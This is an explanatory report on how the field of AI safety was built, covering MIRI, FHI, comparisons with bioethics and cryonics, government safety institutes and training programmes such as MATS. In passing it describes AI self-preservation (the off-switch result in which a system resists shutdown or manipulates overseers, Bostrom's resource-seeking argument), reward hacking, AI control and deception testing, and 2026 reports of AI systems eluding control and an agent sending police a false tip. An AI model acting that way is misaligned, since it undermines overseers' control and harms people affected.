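# Building the field of AI safety: what worked, what failed, and what aviation, nuclear power and medicine can teach it

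## What field-building is, and how AI safety became a field

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes technical research on these systems and political work on the rules that govern them. About 25 years ago it consisted of a few writers whose concern about AI was unusual. Today it has training programmes, dedicated funders, teams inside AI companies and institutes inside governments. Much of this growth came from deliberate effort, which is called field-building.

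A field is a group of people who work on shared problems and know that they share them. At least some of them earn a living from the work. The group has places to publish and argue, ways to train newcomers, and a common standard of good work. Bridgespan's *The Strong Field Framework*, a guide for charitable funders, has much the same list: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding with supporting policy. A subject can go a long time without most of these. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Others took up the idea, but Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, classes most writing before 2000 on the danger from such machines as speculation.

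Field-building means supplying what a subject lacks. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists the steps: convince other practitioners that the topic deserves study, show that progress is possible, write research agendas, found organisations and, if all goes well, help to direct money and interest. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *New Report on Early Field Growth* drew on eight case studies, ranging from bioethics and American geriatrics to cryonics, and concluded that obvious methods such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres often work. However, eight case studies are not enough to establish how often.

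People disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simplest definition, that a project counts if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause, and finds it in tension with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. That definition includes a study of biased hiring software, but many people in the field have meant something much narrower. Burden's history, for example, covers only "existential" safety, the prevention of risks on the scale of human extinction. Researchers who study present-day harms such as discrimination have mostly worked under the name AI ethics, and their relations with AI safety researchers have often been poor.

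Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Burden defines it more broadly, as behaviour that fits what somebody values, whether that is one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, though the same technique can also make them safer. Counts of the field's size use full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two half-time researchers count as one.

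### Two institutes and a blog, 2000 to 2012

The field's oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not start out working on safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was renamed in 2012. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a system friendly to humans, decided that the assumption was wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003, though Burden is less sure of the date.

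In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, with three years of funding from the author and donor James Martin. Sandberg, who worked there, recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first major project, on an EU grant, concerned the ethics of human enhancement, and its members sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI was one risk among several until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

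Neither institute could employ many people, and most of those who joined the field in these years came through the internet. In November 2006 FHI helped to start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future that led to the forum LessWrong. MIRI describes building such communities as its main focus from about 2006 to 2012, so the community that supplied these recruits was itself a result of field-building. Others came from effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with given resources, many of whose members concluded that preventing human extinction was the top priority. According to the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, the people who started both movements were largely academics and individual technology workers, and few were company founders or organisers.

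*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) uses an imaginary computer science student to show how the channel works. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career to match, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in the evenings. The paper presents this path as close to real ones. It argues that the overlapping circles had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain this community.

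The arrangement was cheap and produced committed people when almost no university would have hired them for this work. It also had drawbacks. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reviews several scholars' complaint that ties to effective altruism and neighbouring movements made the field ideologically uniform and kept outsiders out. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Standards of good work suffered most. A community that relies on trust and reputation can do without formal standards for a while. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) was still proposing a first code for the field, including public sharing of research materials and checks that outsiders can follow.

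### Universities and companies, 2013 to 2020

From 2013 MIRI worked on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of an idealised reasoner, which needed no actual AI system. One result, by Nate Soares and colleagues, concerns an AI system that maximises some measure of value and has an off switch. If its designers assign too little value to being switched off, the system has reason to resist. If they assign too much, it has reason to make its overseers press the switch. Burden explains that a system exactly indifferent to being switched off has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

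Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, changed the subject matter after 2012, because researchers could now see roughly what advanced AI might look like. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the point at which a philosophical worry became a technical agenda. It named five problems:

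- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people can check only a fraction of its work;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous trials;
- robustness to distributional shift, or behaving well in conditions unlike those of training.

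An ordinary machine-learning researcher could start on any of these without a view about superintelligence, which widened the pool of potential safety researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and a centre on the future of intelligence started at Cambridge the same year. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training a system on human judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used descendants of that method to make chatbots usable, so it contributed to both alignment and capabilities work. Newcomers in this phase were more often doctoral students and engineers, and they arrived through jobs and conferences as well as forums.

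Political work got its first professional team at about the same time, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. The reasoning was that a technical solution would be of little use if nobody had to adopt it. The programme grew into the institute's largest team. FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. From 2018 it also ran a two-year scheme for young researchers because, Sandberg writes, job applicants had too often been narrow specialists.

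### New organisations from 2021, and governments from 2023

Around 2021, AI safety organisations began to multiply. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an AI company with safety as its stated purpose. Redwood Research began studying how to prevent harm from AI systems that may not be aligned, work it later called AI control. The Alignment Research Center formed a team, now the independent organisation METR, to test whether new models have dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research followed in 2023 with tests for deception. For a few months in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums across the field. Newcomers could now apply to training programmes such as MATS, which placed them with experienced mentors, whereas ten years earlier people had usually entered the field by getting noticed in forum debates.

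The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought new kinds of people into the field. Policy groups grew, and in late 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, which recruited civil servants as well as researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* describes how the field also expanded into technical AI governance, which develops the tools that rules on AI would require, and system safety, which examines both a machine and the organisation around it. People in the field also came to identify less with its older communities. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now describe themselves only as working on AI safety, though this is one writer's impression and the essay gives no count.

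### The end of FHI and the turn at MIRI

Both of the field's founding institutes had left the research stage, or nearly so, by the middle of 2024, for quite different reasons.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, its organisational home. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts. Sandberg writes that one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. He also says the institute's members put too little effort into university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university, and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. Both accounts come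 from inside FHI, and Sandberg warns that his is biased and incomplete.

Lack of money was not the cause. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, and much of it remained unspent because the institute could not hire. The governance programme left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, expressly to get away from the Faculty's restrictions, and it prospered. An institute of this kind gets legitimacy from its host, and the host can withdraw its cooperation whatever the funder thinks.

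MIRI chose to stop prioritising research. It had begun a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push "has, at this point, largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably come ahead of research, and that its main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had also found the public and policymakers more receptive in 2023 than they expected, as when a Senate forum opened with a question about the probability of an AI doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about research and easing pessimism about governments.

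Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She argued that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage, and that over the next few years technical evidence aimed at scientific advisers and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds, and argued that their lack of success therefore says little about whether the problem can be solved. This seems a good objection to the claim that alignment cannot be solved in time, but a weaker one to MIRI's decision, since MIRI could doubt its own chances at research and still leave the work to the many groups that had by then taken it up.

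### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The success of such a field could be judged by its inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are what goes into the field, mainly people and money. Outputs are what its members produce, such as research papers, trained graduates and new institutions. Outcomes are what AI companies and governments do differently as a result.

MIRI after its turn illustrates all of them. Its inputs for 2025 were about $7.1 million in spending and, for communications, roughly seven full-time staff. Its outputs included a draft international agreement and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) was candid about outcomes, even though it was asking for donations at the time. It reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but that it was too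 early to assess the book's impact with confidence or to know whether talk would become action.

Inputs are the easiest to count and to mistake for achievement. The essay *Now What?* points out that nobody would be left to do the work itself if everybody followed a popular argument for field-building, that a person who recruits two others has doubled their own impact. Outputs are better evidence of achievement, but a paper may go unread and an institute may have no influence.

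Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to attribute, partly because the harms that most worry the field lie in the future. As *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* observes, this leaves funders with little useful feedback on which strategies work. By contrast, evaluators of efforts to build the field of early mathematics teaching could look at what happened to pupils as well as at the state of the field (Bridgespan, 2026). AI safety has no comparable outcome to measure, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that the work succeeded or that the danger never existed.

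A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* sees no clear evidence that the safety movement has improved the course of AI, and suggests that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings anyway, since so many films had already spread the idea of dangerous machines. In its own history, MIRI credits developments such as the release of ChatGPT, a company's product, with opening the political debate, which gives the sceptic some support. The argument is strongest against claims about public awareness, which has many causes, and weaker against claims about specific arrangements. When a company lets an outside group test a model before release, for example, one can ask who proposed, designed and carried out the test.

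Field-building can also have harmful outcomes. Safety researchers who join a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general models) may change how it handles danger, but also help it build stronger systems sooner. If field-builders measure success by the number of people placed in such companies, they count both effects as success.

Outcomes can still be measured. Zoë Stemm-Calderon, who directs the Raikes Foundation, told Bridgespan that some funders avoid field-building because it is hard to measure, while others use its complexity as a reason to measure nothing, and that both responses hold the work back. For AI safety, most of the usable evidence comes from dated, public acts, such as a company adopting a testing rule and then keeping or dropping it, the passage of a law whose drafters can be traced, or an institute gaining access to a model it could not otherwise have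 examined.

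## How AI safety won standing with scientists and governments

A field has standing when people outside it think its claims are worth checking and ask its members for advice. In 2010 AI safety had very little. By the end of 2023, several of the world's most cited AI researchers had publicly endorsed its central worry, and two governments had announced institutes to work on it. The American government has since removed "safety" from its institute's name. Research on how other young fields won or lost acceptance helps explain both the rise and the setback.

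### A theory of intellectual movements

Two sociologists, Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied collective efforts to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. They offer four propositions about such movements:

- A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars have complaints about the leading ideas of their day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as jobs, research money and prestige.
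- It does better the more places it has where members can meet possible recruits over a long period, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
- Its success depends on framing, which means presenting its ideas so that they connect with what people in the existing field already care about.

None of the four is about whether the movement is right. In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel told Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, that good new ideas are necessary but insufficient, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. His example was climate policy, where the deniers organised first and blocked legislation although the scientists had better data. A field's standing is therefore only weak evidence that its claims are true.

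Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the theory lists conditions that favour success but hardly explains how they produce it in a particular case. Frickel himself said that case studies, on which most of this research relies, cannot yield general knowledge. The propositions are most useful as a list of things to look for.

### Fields that grew and fields that stalled

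Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, where he wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He chose its eight cases partly because they resembled AI safety in mid-2016.

He studied bioethics most thoroughly. For decades American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but their main professional body, the American Medical Association, left each physician to interpret its principles. In the 1960s heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these theologians and philosophers had already studied the questions, and they shaped early laws and rulings.

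Bioethicists also took over the teaching of medical ethics. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% did, and they used the bioethicists' books because doctors had written no textbooks for such a course. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster, from 4.3% of larger hospitals in a 1983 survey to 60% two years later, after a presidential commission had published a model bill.

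Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Much of it went on obvious things. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops and founded the field's leading journal, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars within three years. The John A. Hartford Foundation, by contrast, had put $451 million into American geriatrics by 2012, with good but less dramatic results. Bioethics cost little to establish in America because nobody was fighting to keep control of medical ethics. The comparison with Europe is the nearest thing in the collection to a controlled test. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, points out that European medical societies never gave up medical ethics, and that bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities.

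Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did much worse. Cryonics means freezing people whom today's medicine cannot save, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in the closest fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Those scientists resented the attention the newcomers received and wrongly suspected that it had brought them a lot of money.

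They then shut the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonics advocate, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. In nanotechnology, the exclusion is on public record. When the American government put its national nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, it largely left out Drexler and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science under the same name.

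The conservative legal movement in the United States recovered from early mistakes. Conservative donors had paid for public-interest law firms organised by region, which tied the firms to local businessmen, who tended to abandon their free-market principles whenever government intervention favoured their own companies. Another branch of the movement, the economic analysis of law, prospered from the start. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended an economics seminar run by its chief organiser, Henry Manne.

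In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz criticised nearly all of this. He told donors to organise by issue, move most of the work to Washington, depend less on business, compete for students at universities, and stop paying for activities that were easy to count but achieved little, such as briefs submitted in other people's court cases. The foundations took his advice, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to a second generation of law firms that won important cases at the Supreme Court. Steven Teles, the movement's main historian, adds that years of debate inside the Federalist Society also led conservatives to abandon several of their own legal doctrines.

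Muehlhauser acknowledges that these histories can prove little. He writes that his summary of bioethics "might be substantially wrong" and that he looked at the other cases less carefully. He planned to spend less than ten hours on the conservative lawyers. He is very uncertain that bad manners and early publicity made any difference to cryonics and nanotechnology, since both fields may have stalled because their central claims were doubtful. This makes it hard to draw lessons from them. If the chemists rejected Drexler's machines because they thought the machines impossible, politeness would not have changed their minds. Luck also played a part in the successes. Environmental groups, for example, had almost no role in passing the 1969 law that became one of their most useful tools in court.

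### From popular book to research problem, 2014 to 2016

In 2010, AI safety looked more like a fringe movement such as cryonics than an established academic field such as bioethics. Its best-known writing was on blogs, its members had done little technical work, and some of them were cryonics enthusiasts. The people associated with it could put off even a sympathetic scientist. Burden recalls that the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to human survival, placed two people who predicted runaway machine intelligence at "the visionary fringe" or beyond it.

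Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was another book for general readers, and it might have repeated the cryonicists' mistake. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, which brought publicity but no scientific authority. Some AI researchers were irritated. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Burden writes that the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed.

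Bostrom's book set out its argument in enough detail for others to criticise it. He reasoned that almost any goal would lead a powerful AI system to seek resources and resist being stopped. Ben Garfinkel replied that we can infer little from this about the systems people will actually build. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows, he noted, leave at least one open, yet engineers build planes with all of them closed. Drexler, by then writing about AI, suggested that advanced AI might take the form of many limited services rather than a single all-purpose agent. Burden concludes that the case for existential risk survived these objections in a more modest and better-tested form. Like the debates at the Federalist Society, the objections led the field to change some of its ideas.

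In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, gathered AI researchers, company leaders and safety advocates behind closed doors in Puerto Rico. The meeting produced an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. The attached list of research topics included employment, law and software verification as well as the control of very capable systems. Thousands of people signed, including many AI researchers with no interest in superintelligence. Elon Musk gave $10 million, and that summer the institute awarded grants to 37 research projects, many at universities.

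The event closely matched Frickel and Gross's account of how scientific movements succeed. It offered money, a meeting place and a frame that AI researchers could accept, and it had a high-status critic from inside the discipline in Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) took the framing further. It discussed "accidents" in machine-learning systems, with the running example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner. AI researchers wrote the paper in the style of their own field, whereas cryonics never had cryobiologists willing to do the equivalent.

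Surveys suggest that machine-learning researchers came to take safety more seriously. In 2016, 49% of those who answered a survey by the project AI Impacts wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that about 70% did in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the later survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. The cause of the change is also uncertain, because AI systems improved enormously in these years and researchers might have become more worried about them without any letters or conferences.

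### The extinction statement and Bletchley

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign and considers such fears misplaced.

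The sentence contained no evidence, and its influence came from the people who signed it. It was short enough that people who disagreed about how likely extinction was, when it might happen and how to prevent it could all sign. After that, a minister or journalist could no longer assume that only outsiders worried about extinction. The company signatures were more awkward, because they raised the suspicion that the companies were advertising the power of their products. That suspicion does not explain why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely, or why Bengio did, since he had no such product to sell.

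In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force he had set up that spring. The Biden administration announced an American one. Other countries followed, and in 2024 ten governments and the European Union's AI office formed an international network of such bodies.

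It is hard to say how much the field contributed to this. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject within months of its release, and Sunak wanted a role for Britain. But the field had experts whom governments could hire, such as Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and became head of AI safety at the American institute. Bioethicists had been in a similar position when the commissions of the 1970s were looking for experts.

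### What became of the institutes

The bioethicists' influence lasted because it became part of statutes, court rulings and the accreditation rules for hospitals and medical schools. Ministers and presidents created the AI institutes by executive decision rather than by statute, so their successors could change them the same way.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on whether people could lose control of AI systems.

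The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had support in both parties, yet it narrowly escaped deep cuts early in Donald Trump's second term. In May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a planned name that kept the word "safety", but the name announced on 3 June was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since companies took part voluntarily.

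The centre's new remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess rival countries' systems, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. It doesn't mention discrimination or loss of human control. The advocacy group ARI nevertheless thought the old core mission was continuing under a new name, and for model testing it was largely right. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

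The centre was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A presidential order from late September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines the new term as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. The centre's published remit repeats the six tasks of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

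Less noticed events did more damage. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The centre had also played a minor part when the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's.

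By November the centre still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials anonymously told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics, or deference to the AI industry, will influence the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's by the AP's estimate, or slightly more than a sixth by Transformer's.

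The British institute has no legal power over AI companies either, but it has kept its standing better. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that British testers found and none that American testers found. The American centre lacks a government that wants to hear from it. Technical skill can hardly explain the difference, since Transformer also says the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

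### The quarrel with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers had earned their own standing by measuring present-day harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for identifying people's sex from photographs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Their field was closely related to AI safety, much as cryobiology was to cryonics.

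Relations were at their worst in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues argued that language models string words together without understanding them. The four replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual ones, including exploiting workers, taking data without consent, and concentrating power in a few companies. They also argued that talk of almighty machines advertises those companies' products and distracts from the people responsible for them. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the fear of superintelligence to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

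Safety researchers also complained that their critics attacked the movement's friends and funders without answering its arguments. They said that if waiting for proof would be fatal, a danger shouldn't be ignored just because it was called speculative. They also thought the critics underrated what the systems could do. Some were dismissive of the critics' concerns. When a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru in May 2023, he replied that such concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as his own. Google had forced Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over the "parrots" paper, though the company said she had resigned.

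Ethics researchers' charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms has been partly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about extinction worried more about it but no less about present harms, which remained their greater concern. A summit, however, can cover only so many topics. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained to Sunak that it favoured big technology companies and marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most. The ethics researchers seem to have been wrong that talk of extinction distracts the public, but at least partly right that it distracts governments.

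Recent events have weakened the view that loss of control is pure fantasy. The Associated Press describes "alarming reports" in 2026 of AI systems eluding their makers' control, though that is still far from extinction. It also mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. People worried about loss of control and people worried about present-day harms could both cite that case, since an autonomous system did something nobody wanted and the likely victim is whoever the police question because of the tip.

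The quarrel between safety and ethics researchers left the safety side without allies who knew how to audit systems already in use and had links with unions and civil-rights groups. Ethics researchers had less access to the new institutes and their budgets. When the British and American governments narrowed those institutes' remits in 2025, bias fell outside the British remit, and neither bias nor loss of control appeared in the American one. The two groups did not oppose these changes together, though doing so might not have prevented them.

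Attempts to bring the two groups together began early. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the groups' problems overlap and that today's rules will shape how societies handle later systems. The *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by governments at Bletchley and chaired by Bengio, covers bias, privacy and jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Researchers have been slower to work together. *Mind the Gap!*, the 2025 study of the two fields, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

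## How people are recruited and trained, and which people are missing

By 2026 AI safety had far more applicants than places, yet its organisations still said they could not fill important jobs. This is because training programmes mostly produce junior researchers, while employers most lack people who can supervise researchers, run organisations or deal with governments.

### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese estimated the field's size in 2022 at about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 1,100, including about 600 in technical work. For each organisation he can find, he checks the team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then makes "an intuitive guess" at how many people there work on safety.

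On these totals the field nearly tripled in three years, but part of the increase comes from better counting, because the 2025 list includes organisations that McAleese had missed in 2022. The new list also overstates the field's past size and understates its growth, because it gives every organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year the company started. The technical organisations on the list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs at their present size, whereas McAleese's estimate at the time was 300. Technical research grew by a little over half in three years if measured from 386, but doubled if measured from 300. His published growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, has the same weakness. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential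 risk from AI, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

McAleese's current total is probably too low, especially for AI companies. He counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These numbers come from the companies' research agendas and publications, a method he concedes misses people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader put DeepMind's team at more than 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical FTEs there, where McAleese has 10. There are errors in the other direction too. A researcher at the Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff work on the governance of very advanced AI. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions had always been upward and calculated that, if the pattern holds, the current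 count is 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that his change of method explains some of the revisions.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring, nobody had published a reliable 2026 count of people working on AI safety by that spring. The closest estimate comes from a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The companies would not give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. Anthropic had 119 of them.

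Glass.ai used a broader definition than McAleese, including security staff, temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. Its larger number is therefore not evidence that the teams grew. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic argued that safety work is spread across its main teams, which may well be true and would make any count by job title unreliable. The companies could settle most of the disagreement by each publishing a figure and the definition behind it.

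### From first course to first job

Newcomers usually start with a university reading group or an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs the best-known courses, in which participants read about alignment or governance and discuss it online in small groups. People who want to do technical research also need to know how to train neural networks and examine how they work. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches this in a few intensive weeks and publishes its materials for people who prefer to study alone.

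The next step is a research project with an experienced mentor. SPAR offers these part-time and online, without a stipend, which makes it easy to expand. It accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS, according to Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors.

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is full-time and harder to enter. Its first full-scale round had 31 participants, whom it calls fellows, and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). For summer 2026, it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). Fellows spend 12 weeks on a project in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Each receives $15,000 and a $12,000 computing budget, along with housing, meals and a research manager who supports the project alongside the mentor. About three quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months, also funded by MATS.

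MATS estimates that its initial application form takes an hour or two. Applicants who advance may face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews over about two months. Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, when it accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS also accepted all the mentors who applied in 2022 and 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 round.

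For the summer of 2026, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, an offer rate of 5.4%. It is one of a set of unsigned analyses that appear to come from inside MATS but are on a different website, so the number of applications is less certain than the number of places. The 5.4% rate may also not be comparable with either of Kidd's percentages. According to these analyses, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest on research, technical and personal skills. About 600 of the scored applicants then chose mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked them.

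Few people go through these stages in order. Some go straight to a mentored project, and others repeat a stage or leave for a doctorate. One former MATS fellow wished they had attended a year later, after learning more machine learning at ARENA, and worried that having already attended would spoil their chance of getting in again.

### What graduates do next

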